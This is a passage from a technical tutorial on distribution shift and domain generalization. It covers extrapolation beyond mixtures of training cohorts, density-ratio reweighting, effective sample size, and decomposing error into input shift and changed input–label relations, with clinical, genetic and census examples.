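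In Colored MNIST, with η = 7, the colour rule's worst case is 20% + 2 × 7 × (20% − 15%) = 90%, which matches the actual figure. With η = 0.5, its worst case is 25%, the same as for shape, so a modest allowance for extrapolation is enough to make shape the safer choice. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) points out, for essentially the same set of weights, that η = −1/D gives the plain average over cohorts and η = 0 gives the worst-cohort risk. As η grows without limit, only models with equal risks across cohorts keep a finite worst case.

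This extrapolation works only in directions in which the training cohorts differ. If the colour had agreed with the label in 90% of cases in both cohorts, no weights would have reached 10%, and each rule would have had the same risk in both cohorts. The weights can also describe an impossible population. About 60% of OLVG's patients and none of Maasstad's had had cardiac surgery, so a weight of −0.1 on OLVG and 1.1 on Maasstad would put the share of patients with prior cardiac surgery at −6%. The worst case over all allowed weights can include such populations, which makes it too pessimistic.

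Equal risks may also be the wrong aim. If outcomes are noisier at one hospital, a model can equalise its risks by making worse predictions at the others. Bellot and van der Schaar describe a related problem, in which an unmeasured factor affects both the inputs and the outcome. A model that uses only the causes of the outcome is then safest when the measured inputs change a lot, but a pooled model may do better when the unmeasured factor changes.

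### Extrapolation over many rounds

Outside the hull, the worst case for a given model again occurs at one of a few corner points, so finding it is no harder than inside. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) studies a game with T rounds to see whether extrapolation is harder in some other sense. In each round, a learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses a combination of cohorts, and the learner observes the resulting loss and may change the model. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best over all the rounds.

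If the adversary can use only mixtures, the learner's regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as log T, and pooled training on all the populations seen so far achieves this rate. If negative weights are allowed and the adversary can react to each model, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round falls to zero. If negative weights are still allowed but the adversary must fix all its choices in advance, regret grows at least as fast as √T. Pooled training with added noise can achieve that rate, but the optimisation it requires is NP-hard, so it can't be done efficiently unless P = NP.

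The difficulty comes from subtracting one loss from another. Suppose a model has a single parameter b, and its losses on two cohorts are b² and b⁴ + b²/2. Both losses are bowl-shaped with a minimum at zero, so the best b for either is easy to find. With weights of 2 and −1, the combined loss is 1.5b² − b⁴, which rises as b moves away from zero in either direction, then falls without limit once b is more than about 0.87 from zero. Following the slope downhill from near zero would lead back to zero and miss the lower losses far away.

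Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that pooled training, or its noisy version, is optimal in both games. This is compatible with Colored MNIST because their learner sees each new population after making its choice and can retrain on it. Someone who deploys a model once, at a hospital that contributed no data, can't retrain this way. The results also assume strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks generally don't have.

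### New combinations of familiar attributes

An input that occurs in none of the cohorts has zero frequency in any affine combination of them. Any claim about such inputs therefore needs an assumption about how they arise. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) consider targets that combine familiar attributes in new ways.

Their running example is Waterbirds, a set of images in which waterbirds and landbirds appear against water or land. Suppose the training data contain waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds, but no waterbirds on land. Code each group with four numbers that indicate waterbird, landbird, water and land. A waterbird on land is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and

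(1, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0).

The code for a waterbird on land equals the code for a landbird on land, minus the code for a landbird on water, plus the code for a waterbird on water. The weights are +1, −1 and +1, which sum to one. The discrete affine hull of the training groups is the set of all attribute combinations whose codes are weighted sums of the training groups' codes, with weights that sum to one.

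The code alone doesn't tell us what the missing images look like. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the logarithm of an image's probability within a group is a sum of one term for the bird, one for the background and a constant for the group. The weights then apply to logarithms, so the groups' probabilities multiply and divide:

P(x | waterbird, land) ∝ P(x | landbird, land) × P(x | waterbird, water) / P(x | landbird, water).

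In a medical example, a shadow appears on scanner A in 10% of healthy patients and 50% of sick ones. On scanner B, it appears in 20% of healthy patients, and no sick patient has been scanned yet. For a yes-or-no finding, the same rule applies to the odds. Scanner B raises the odds in healthy patients from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If it raises the odds in sick patients by the same factor, they go from 1 to 2.25, and the shadow should appear in 69% of sick patients. This prediction is wrong if scanner B hides the shadow only in sick patients, and the training data would not reveal the error.

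Two groups are not enough when the attributes always occur together. If the only groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, no weights produce a waterbird on land, because the waterbird group would need a weight of 1 to match the bird and 0 to match the background. The startup that compared older male patients with healthy students had the same problem. Adding healthy older men would have brought all four combinations of age and disease into the discrete affine hull. With ten yes-or-no attributes, 11 well-chosen groups can cover all 1,024 combinations.

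Mahajan and colleagues prove that their assumptions give no guarantee outside this hull. Inside it, a classifier still needs a correction before use, because ordinary training gives zero probability to absent groups. The correction requires the group frequencies in the target population, known or guessed, and assumes that each group looks the same there as in training.

### Smooth relationships

If the relation between input and outcome is smooth enough, its behaviour on the training range limits what it can do nearby. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) shows that this can allow accurate predictions well outside the training range.

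If an input runs from −1 to 1 in training and up to 1.25 in the target, a degree-10 polynomial whose values stay between −1 and 1 on the training range can reach about 512 at 1.25. A tiny error in fitting the high-degree part of a curve can therefore become very large a short way outside the training range. In general, an error of degree k can grow by a factor of about z^k / 2, where ω is the edge of the target range and z = ω + √(ω² − 1), which is 2 when ω = 1.25. Extrapolation is stable if the high-degree parts of the true relation shrink fast enough to offset this growth.

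Adcock and colleagues study holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. They prove that the error falls towards zero as noise-free training data accumulate, for every target distribution within a certain range, even one that doesn't overlap the training range. The smoother the function, the wider the range on which this holds. Bounds that add a distance between the training and target distributions can't show this, because that distance stays the same however much data one collects. In experiments on the weight of an aircraft wing and on fluid flow, neural networks' error outside the training distribution also fell with more data, even though the distance was large.

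The type of model also matters. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, continue in straight lines outside their training data. Suppose such a network fits x² between −1 and 4, then continues with the curve's slope at 4, which is 8. At x = 10, it would predict 64 instead of 100. Continuing in a straight line would be correct if the true relation were linear.

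Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its structure matches the process that generated the data. This condition is too strict if generalising means having a small error, because Adcock and colleagues obtain small errors from approximations. But their theorem uses a specially constructed family of neural networks with smooth tanh units, and assumes that training finds the best-fitting member.

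*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) gives error bounds for a target range that doesn't overlap the training range, without using labels from the target range. The neural networks in the same study failed to extrapolate.

Clinical data often break the smoothness assumption. A treatment threshold can make outcomes jump at a particular lab value, and a new definition of sepsis can change labels abruptly. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (Hay and Sharon, 2026) proposes a method that may be more suitable where there is reliable outside knowledge. It starts from an anchor, a function with a proven limit on its distance from the truth in the target range. If the fitted model is further from the anchor than this limit, the method moves it to the nearest function within the limit. For a drug's effect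 at doses outside the training data, the anchor could be an established pharmacological model, but someone would first have to prove how far that model can be from the truth at those doses.

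## Measure where the target population lies

A team can estimate the target population's distance from the hull without any labelled target cases. It needs only some of the target's inputs, such as the records of patients whose outcomes are still unknown.

### Two different hulls

The convex hull of the cohorts is a set of distributions, and is easy to confuse with the convex hull of the data points, which contains every weighted average of individual records. Averaging the ages of a 40-year-old patient and an 80-year-old patient gives 60, but an even mixture of a population of 40-year-olds and a population of 80-year-olds contains no 60-year-olds.

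Suppose a lab value is normally distributed with variance 1 in every population, with a mean of 0 in one cohort, 4 in the other and 2 in the target. No mixture of the two cohorts comes close to the target's distribution. An even mixture, for example, has two peaks and a dip at 2, where the target peaks. The target is therefore outside the hull, even though about 95% of its values lie between 0 and 4.

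Total variation distance measures this gap on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the shares of cases that two distributions place in the same set of values. By symmetry, the even mixture is the closest one to the target. The two differ most on values between 0.66 and 3.34, which include 82.1% of the target and 25.6% of the mixture, so the target is about 0.57 from the hull.

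The hull of data points can also mislead by excluding a patient from the same population as the training data. Suppose a model is trained on 100 of 101 patients from a single population, each with 50 unrelated measurements. The remaining patient has a 2 in 101 chance of being the highest or lowest on any one measurement, and about a 63% chance of being so on at least one of the 50. A patient who is highest or lowest on even one measurement is outside the hull.

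The hull of data points does matter when a team reweights individual training cases to make their averages match the target's. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic Projection Alignment* that an exact match is impossible if the target's averages lie outside that hull. In that case, their method aims for the nearest averages inside it.

Reweighting individual cases is more flexible than mixing whole cohorts. In the lab value example, giving more weight to records near 2 in both cohorts can reproduce the target's input distribution exactly. Under covariate shift, this reweighting is enough to estimate a model's risk on the target, even though the target is outside the hull.

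### Turn a classifier into density ratios

The right weight for a case is its density ratio, w(x), which is the frequency of input x in the target divided by its frequency in the training mixture. As with the weighted rule for combining the cohorts' models, a classifier can take the place of the separate frequencies. Label every training record 0 and every target record 1, whatever the patient's diagnosis, and train the classifier to predict this label. If η(x) is the predicted probability that a record with inputs x comes from the target, Bayes' rule gives

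w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × η(x) / (1 − η(x)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of training and target records.

With 8,000 training records and 2,000 target records, a kind of patient who is equally common in both has η = 0.2, and the ratio is 4 × 0.25 = 1. A kind of patient with η = 0.5 has a ratio of 4, so such patients are four times as common in the target data as in the training data.

A flexible classifier can memorise its training records and give them probabilities that are too extreme. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore calculates ratios only for records that the classifier did not train on. It also sets any limits on extreme probabilities in advance and reports those limits.

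Such limits matter because a small error in a probability near 1 changes the weight a lot. In the example, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 196, and 0.99 gives 396. This is one reason *KMM-CP* (2026) describes the method as sensitive to the classifier's calibration. *KMM-CP* instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses the weights directly so that a large set of weighted averages over the training data matches the same averages over the target data.

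When the target and the training data overlap very little, the true density ratios can be very large. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) uses a relative density ratio, which compares the target with a blend of the target and the training mixture. If the target makes up 10% of the blend, the ratio cannot exceed 10, and a true ratio of 100 becomes about 9.2. The resulting weights are more stable, but they no longer reproduce the target exactly. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions another option, telescoping, which builds a chain of intermediate distributions between the training mixture and the target, estimates the ratio for each step and multiplies the results.

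To estimate the risk on the target, multiply the loss on each labelled test case from the training cohorts by its density ratio, then take the average. This is valid only under covariate shift. (The same weights can also be used in training; see "Choose a training objective".)

### Calculate the effective sample size

If a few records have most of the weight, any weighted average will be noisy. The effective sample size measures this:

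effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose 950 of 1,000 training records each have a weight of 0.1 and the other 50 each have a weight of 18.1. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 16,390, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000 / 16,390, or about 61. A weighted average of the 1,000 records is roughly as precise as an average of 61 records from the target population, because 50 records carry over 90% of the weight.

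*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) expresses the effective sample size as a fraction of the records. As the sample grows, this fraction approaches one divided by the average density ratio in the target population. For the lab value centred at 2, the fraction is about 27% if the two cohorts have equal weight, so reweighting would work well.

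They also work out what happens when the target differs slightly on many inputs. If there are d independent normal inputs and the target's mean is λ standard deviations higher on each, the fraction is exp(−dλ²). With λ = 0.5 and 30,000 training records, this gives:

| Inputs | Best accuracy at telling target from training | Effective fraction | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 78% | 23,364 |
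| 10 | 79% | 8.2% | 2,463 |
| 32 | 92% | 0.034% | 10 |

The accuracies assume equal numbers of target and training records. No input has shifted further in the last row than in the first. With enough inputs, almost any two populations become easy to tell apart, and almost no training records remain useful for reweighting.

Adding an input can't increase the effective fraction, even if the input is unrelated to the label. Maia Polo and Vicente simulated a label that depended on only one input and trained decision trees with the exact density ratios. The trees' error still rose with the number of irrelevant inputs. They also ran experiments on ten real datasets, most of them padded with random noise to 32 inputs. Selecting the inputs most informative about the label before estimating the weights gave lower errors than weighting on all the inputs, often even when that weighting used the true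 weights.

Removing an input can break the covariate shift assumption that the same inputs carry the same risk in both populations. Suppose a disease's risk rises with age but is the same everywhere for patients with the same age and lab results. If the target's patients are older and the model doesn't use age, the same lab results will correspond to a higher risk in the target population than in the training data.

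The effective sample size can also miss parts of the target that have no counterpart in training, because it depends only on the weights of training records. Suppose a fifth of the target's patients are over 80, no training patient is, and the two populations are otherwise identical. Every training record then has the same weight, so the effective sample size equals the full sample size. The true density ratios, however, would average 0.8 over the training records instead of 1. The classifier should also give the patients over 80 probabilities close to 1, so inspecting the target records with the highest probabilities can help find them.

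### Find the nearest mixture of cohorts

Density ratios treat the training data as one pool, so they don't show where the target lies relative to the hull. To measure that, the team has to find the target's projection onto the hull, which is the mixture of cohorts closest to the target.

Suppose surgical patients make up 60% of hospital 1, none of hospital 2 and 45% of the target, while patients on ventilators make up 20%, 40% and 45%. Giving hospital 1 a weight of 0.75 matches the target's share of surgical patients exactly but puts only 25% of patients on ventilators. The closest mixture on both measures together gives hospital 1 a weight of 0.65, with 39% surgical patients and 27% on ventilators. Its distance from the target is √(0.06² + 0.18²), or about 0.19. The distance can't be zero, because no mixture of the two hospitals has more than 40% of its patients on ventilators.

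A short list of averages can miss large differences between the target population and the reweighted training data. Amoukou and colleagues describe a measurement that is −2 or +2 in the target, with equal probability, and −1 or +1 in the reweighted training data. Both have a mean of 0, but half of the target values lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and none of the training values do.

A kernel mean embedding solves this problem by comparing a practically unlimited list of averages. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity between two records, and represents each population by its average similarity to every possible record. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, note that with common kernels, two different distributions never have the same embedding. The embedding of a mixture is the mixture of the embeddings, so the squared distance between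 the target T and a mixture with weights q_1 to q_D is

s(T, T) − 2 × sum over d of q_d s(T, d) + sum over c and d of q_c q_d s(c, d),

where s(c, d) is the average similarity between a record from population c and one from population d. Standard software can find the weights that minimise this, subject to their being non-negative and summing to one.

If the team has some target labels, it can instead choose the weights by comparing losses. In *Mixture Weight Estimation and Model Prediction in Multi-source Multi-target Domain Adaptation*, Deng, Kuzborskij and Mahdavi (2023) measure the gap between a model's loss on the target and its loss on each cohort. They choose weights that minimise the largest weighted sum of these gaps across models, with a penalty for putting a lot of weight on small cohorts. If all the cohorts were equally far from the target, the penalty would give the same weights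 as pooled training. The method isn't quite a projection, because a target exactly halfway between two cohorts still has a gap to each of them.

The remaining distance means little without a reference. Holding out each cohort in turn and measuring its distance from the nearest mixture of the others can provide one. Every population should contribute the same number of records, because small samples look further apart. The target's inputs should take the held-out cohort's place among the populations being mixed, so that each distance is measured against the same number of populations.

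If the target is further away than any of the cohorts, that is some evidence that it is unusual, but with only five cohorts the evidence is weak. Even if all six populations came from the same source, there would be a one in six chance that the target was the furthest. With 19 cohorts, the chance would be one in 20.

### When the distance misleads

A target population can be far from the training data for reasons that don't affect the task, such as the hospital name printed on the X-rays in the earlier example. The EEG cohorts in the Parkinson's study raise the same problem (see "Test on whole cohorts held out of training").

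One solution is to measure the distance only on what matters to the model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe methods that compare the training and target data in a space derived from the model. Amoukou and colleagues sort the values of each input into ten bins, do the same with the model's predictions, and match the share of records in each bin. They argue that a team doesn't need the full density ratio if the matched quantities capture every way two candidate models could disagree. Their estimates of error on the target were 30–70% better than those from earlier methods. But if a model ignores an input it should use, a distance based on the model may leave out that input too, and the target will look closer than it should.

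A short distance doesn't prove the model is safe either, because concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, as it did at the third hospital in the earlier example with two types of patient.

In practice, though, a change in the inputs may indicate how much else has changed. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects that repeated social science experiments at 65 sites, and tried to predict each site's result from another site's data. Adjusting for participants' age, sex, education and similar characteristics often didn't make the predictions more accurate, so covariate shift alone couldn't explain the differences between sites.

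They then measured both kinds of shift in standard deviations. For the inputs, they divided the difference between the two sites' means on each characteristic by the standard deviation, then took the root mean square across characteristics. If two characteristics differ by 0.5 and 0.1 standard deviations, the result is 0.36. The relation between these characteristics and the outcome, measured on a similar scale, usually shifted less than the inputs did.

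This pattern makes sense if sites differ in many small, accidental ways that affect measured and unmeasured characteristics alike. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases, where each site tries to follow the same protocol. The conclusion would not apply to a hospital that has switched to a new definition of sepsis.

### Evidence that distance predicts a loss of accuracy

The same shift can affect two models very differently. The tutorial *Covariate shift* uses intensive care records to create a training population in which most patients spent time on a ward first, and a target population in which most were admitted to intensive care right away. Both populations cover the full range of delays before intensive care. A linear model's AUROC for sepsis fell from 0.59 to 0.50, no better than chance, while a non-linear model's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. Sepsis was especially common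 among patients admitted right away, but the linear model had learned that risk falls steadily as the delay gets shorter, so it predicted the lowest risk for some of the patients at highest risk. Any distance calculated from the inputs alone would have been the same for both models.

For a fixed model, some of the largest tests come from genetics. A polygenic score predicts a trait such as height by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 people whom the UK Biobank labelled as white British, then applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. They measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training data. (With a single training population, the hull is just one point.)

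The correlation between distance and accuracy averaged −0.95 across the traits. Even among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the furthest tenth than in the nearest tenth. Accuracy in that furthest tenth was about the same as in the nearest tenth of Hispanic and Latino participants.

The correlation of −0.95 is partly built into the method. Ding and colleagues calculated each person's accuracy from a statistical model that assumes every variant has the same effect in everyone. In the simplest version of that model, the formula for accuracy includes a measure of distance. But they also compared the scores with people's measured height, in groups ordered by distance, and found that accuracy had a correlation of −0.92 with distance.

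A plausible reason polygenic scores lose accuracy in other populations is that many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited along with variants that do, and these associations vary between populations. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) found that, for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes, differences in these associations and in how common the variants are could explain 70–80% of the loss of accuracy when scores from European data are used for people of African ancestry.

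Later work showed a less regular relationship. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, compared predictions with measured values for 15 traits in 69,500 people. For height, accuracy within groups declined almost steadily with distance. For weight, it did not, and for white blood cell count it dropped to nearly zero a short distance from the training data. The trend also depended on how performance was measured. For type 2 diabetes, the share of true cases that the score identified generally rose at large distances.

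They also found that genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual squared errors for height. This is consistent with the trend for groups, because an individual's error is mostly chance. If errors are normally distributed and the average squared error is 50% higher in one half of a population than in the other, the half a person belongs to explains only about 2% of the variation in squared error. More importantly, for most of the traits, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more of the variation than genetic distance did.

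How closely accuracy tracks distance also depends on the training population. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* tested scores for whether people take up smoking. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96 for the score trained on people of European ancestry and −0.33 for the one trained on people of African ancestry. A team that wants to use distance as a warning sign should therefore check it against errors on its own outcome in labeled cohorts.

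### Cohorts as random draws

As an alternative to the hull, Li and colleagues propose treating the cohorts and the target as independent random draws from a distribution of populations. If lab values are centred at 0 in one hospital and 4 in another, a hospital centred at 2 is plausible under this view, even though it is not a mixture of the other two.

The method represents each cohort by its kernel mean embedding and fits a ball around most of these points. The setting ν limits the share of cohorts left outside the ball, and γ increases the ball's squared radius. The method then chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over all the populations in the ball. Unlike the hull, the ball can exclude an extreme cohort and include populations that are not mixtures of the cohorts.

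Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cohorts will be such that the chance of a new population falling outside the ball is at most

ν + 6C / (γ√D) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2D),

where D is the number of cohorts and C is the highest similarity between a record and itself. (This assumes that the cohorts' distributions are known exactly; a further term covers sampling error.) With C = 1, γ = 1 and both ν and δ at 0.05, the limit for five cohorts is about 3.3, which is useless for a probability. It takes 3,600 cohorts to bring it down to 17%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative when there are few cohorts, and they tested the method on stocking decisions and investment portfolios, not on medical prediction.

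The comparison with held-out cohorts also assumes random draws, and it gives exact odds even for five cohorts. The ball has the advantage of requiring no data from the target. If the embeddings include the labels, it can also allow for concept shift of the kind seen among the cohorts. But the guarantee is for a hospital picked at random from the same source. It does not apply if the developers picked the target because it was different, such as the first rural hospital to use a model trained in cities.

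## Separate a change in inputs from a change in their relation to the label

A model's error rate can rise on a target population for two reasons. The population may have a larger share of the kinds of patients the model already often got wrong, or patients with the same findings may have different outcomes. Under covariate shift, only the first reason applies, and giving more weight to training patients who resemble those in the target population can help.

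Reweighting can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and label, because every training patient's outcome still comes from the old relation. If that relation has changed, the team needs labelled cases from the target population, a missing variable that explains the difference, or a different model. Amoukou and colleagues do not expect any reweighting method to be reliable if no single model does well on both populations.

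A change in how the inputs relate to the label may not be visible in the inputs alone. Distinguishing it from a change in the inputs therefore takes some labelled cases from the target population, though usually fewer than training a new model would.

### Split the rise in error

Suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, and a model's error rate is 5% on the young patients and 15% on the old ones. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. In the target population, 40% are young and 60% are old, and the error rates are 8% and 25%. The overall rate there is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 25% = 18.2%, a rise of 11.2 points.

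Applying the training error rates to the target's age mix gives an error rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%. The change in the patients' ages therefore accounts for 4.0 points of the rise, and the changed relation between inputs and label accounts for the other 7.2.

This split depends on the order of the steps, and neither order is more correct. Changing the relation first gives 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 25% = 11.4%, so the relation would account for 4.4 points and the inputs for 6.8. The method does not work if the training data contain no old patients, because there is then no training error rate to apply to them.

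### Compare the populations where they overlap

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separate the two changes by comparing how inputs relate to the label in each population, using only inputs that occur in both. If an input has frequency p in training and q in the target, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to pq / (p + q), which is zero if the input is missing from either population.

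In the example, the weight is 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 for young patients and 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15 for old ones. Scaled to sum to one, these become 64% and 36%. The comparison then goes from training to target in three steps:

| Age mix | Error rates by age | Overall error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training | 7.0% | |
| Shared | Training | 8.6% | +1.6 |
| Shared | Target | 14.1% | +5.5 |
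| Target | Target | 18.2% | +4.1 |

In general, let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the model's average loss on cases with input x in the training population P and the target Q. Let E_P, E_S and E_Q be averages over the training, shared and target inputs. The rise in risk is

(E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q]).

The first term is large when the target has more of the familiar cases that the model often gets wrong, and reweighting may help. The middle term is the effect of the change in the relation between inputs and label. The last term is large when the model does badly on cases that are rare or absent in training, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

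If the training data had contained only young patients, the shared distribution would contain only young patients too. The error rate would rise from 5% to 18.2%, and the three terms would be 0, 3.0 and 10.2 points. Nobody could tell whether the relation had changed for old patients, because the training data would include none to compare them with.

A classifier that separates training records from target records gives the weights, as it did for density ratios. When it is fit on equal numbers of each, a training record's weight is its predicted probability of coming from the target, and a target record's weight is its predicted probability of coming from training. These weights can't exceed 1, so they avoid the extreme values that make density ratios unstable.

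Cai and colleagues tried the method on 2018 US census records, using shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, and deliberately left education out of the inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The middle term accounted for a substantial part of the drop. After they added education, a model trained only on West Virginia data reached 70% in Maryland.

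They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The last term dominated, and adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in training, the first term was larger, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The decomposition suggested a remedy that worked in each case, but a team that hadn't designed the shift would have had to guess that education was the missing variable.

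### What a large middle term can mean

A change in P(Y|X) may come from a change in prevalence. Cai and colleagues suggest checking for this by using the label in place of the inputs in the decomposition. Suppose a model misses 30% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones at both sites. If prevalence rises from 2% to 20%, the model's error rate rises from 5.5% to 10%, and the label-based decomposition attributes the whole increase to prevalence.

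Another possibility is that the outcome has become harder to predict. Suppose the model in the first example predicts that every patient is healthy, so its error rates equal the disease rates. These rise from 5% to 8% in young patients and from 15% to 25% in old ones. Both are still below 50%, so "healthy" remains the best prediction for everyone. A model that uses only age can't do better on the target, however many target labels it trains on, but a new variable might help.

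Regret can reveal this situation because it compares the model with the best one for the target. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculated a version of regret for five widely used tabular benchmarks. They trained a model on the largest demographic group in each and tested it on the smallest. Regret was small, so the relation learned on one group mostly carried over to the other.

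The relation can also change when the target is inside the hull. Suppose two hospitals have identical inputs, but a certain finding means a 10% risk at one and a 30% risk at the other. If they supply 90% and 10% of the training data, the pooled risk for that finding is 12%. A target that mixes the same two populations in shares of 30% and 70% is inside the hull, but its risk for that finding is 24%. Reweighting the two cohorts can help if we can determine the weights from target labels. Reweighting patients by their inputs can't, because the inputs haven't changed.

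The result also depends on which representation of the inputs the team examines. Cai and colleagues studied a classifier of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary network, most of the loss came from changes in the distribution of its learned features. Using the same images and labels, they then examined a network trained to make the features of old and new images hard to tell apart (see "Choose a training objective"). The loss from changed features was smaller, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels was larger, and the network did no better overall.

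### Test whether the relation has changed

Two samples from the same population differ a little. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) describes DetectShift, a set of tests for whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The tests cover the inputs, the labels, the two jointly, the labels given the inputs, and the inputs given the labels.

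They measure each difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the target's cases. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. One classifier tries to tell target records from training records by their inputs, and another uses the inputs and the label together. These give KL(X) and KL(X, Y), and the divergence for the relation follows by subtraction:

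KL(Y|X) = KL(X, Y) − KL(X).

In the example where the model calls everyone healthy, KL(X) is 0.382 and KL(Y|X) is 0.024. The shift in age is 16 times larger than the change in the relation on this scale, but the changed relation accounts for 7.2 of the 11.2 extra points of error in the first calculation. A test for shift can't replace the decomposition, because the size of a shift doesn't determine how much error it adds.

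To test the inputs, DetectShift shuffles the tags that mark each record as training or target, recalculates the divergence, and repeats this many times. If 3 of 100 shuffles give a divergence at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.04. The tests for the labels and the joint distribution work the same way. To test the inputs given the label, DetectShift shuffles tags only among records with the same label.

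DetectShift can rarely shuffle labels among records with the same inputs, because few patients match on every measurement. To test whether the relation between inputs and label has changed, it instead fits a model of P(Y|X) to the training and target records together and replaces the target's labels with sets of random draws from this model. If the real labels produce a larger divergence than nearly all the random sets, the relation has probably changed.

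This last test has a weaker guarantee than the others, which keep the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. If the fitted model of P(Y|X) is poor, the test may flag a change in the relation when there is none. The limit on the extra false alarms depends on the model's error over all the tested target records together, so a good fit matters more when more records are tested.

Maia Polo and colleagues give no minimum number of target labels. Their simulations used 1,000 or 5,000 labelled target cases with one to three inputs, and their experiments on real data used thousands. When labels are scarce but unlabelled records are plentiful, they suggest first training the classifier on inputs alone, then using its output as a single summary of the inputs. The test for a change in the relation between inputs and label cannot be run without target labels.

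A team that only wants to compare error rates within a few groups can use a standard sample size calculation. Suppose it knows the training error rates precisely and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the 5% significance level. It would need about 115 labelled old patients from the target to detect a rise from 15% to 25% in that group, and about 480 labelled young patients to detect a rise from 5% to 8% in theirs.

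### Evidence from tabular data

Liu and colleagues applied the decomposition to three prediction tasks from US census surveys and two from traffic records. Of 169 pairs of training and target populations with accuracy drops of more than eight points, they attribute over half of the drop to a changed relation in 87% (their introduction puts the share of pairs due mainly to a changed relation at 80%). They examined seven pairs in detail:

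| Prediction | Training → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
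| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the covariate shift in the last pair artificially, by resampling Californians by age. Across thousands of model configurations, accuracy on the training population explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy for this pair, but only 19% for California and Puerto Rico. Choosing the model that does best on the training population therefore works much less well when the relation between inputs and label changes.

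For Puerto Rico, they also looked for the people whose outcomes had changed most. They fitted one model to each population, weighted both towards the shared distribution, and used a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed. The models disagreed most about college-educated people working in fields such as management, business and education. This suggested that language might matter, so they added each person's English proficiency as an input, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

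In California, the new variable raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a team that chose variables by how much they improved accuracy on the training data would probably have left it out. It also made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended the analysis to 7,650 shifts by training on each of 51 states or territories and testing on each of the other 50, for each of the three census tasks. They conclude that changes in the relation make up most of these shifts. But the plots behind this conclusion show only the 500 pairs per task with the largest loss from a changed relation, so they don't establish how common such changes are across all pairs.

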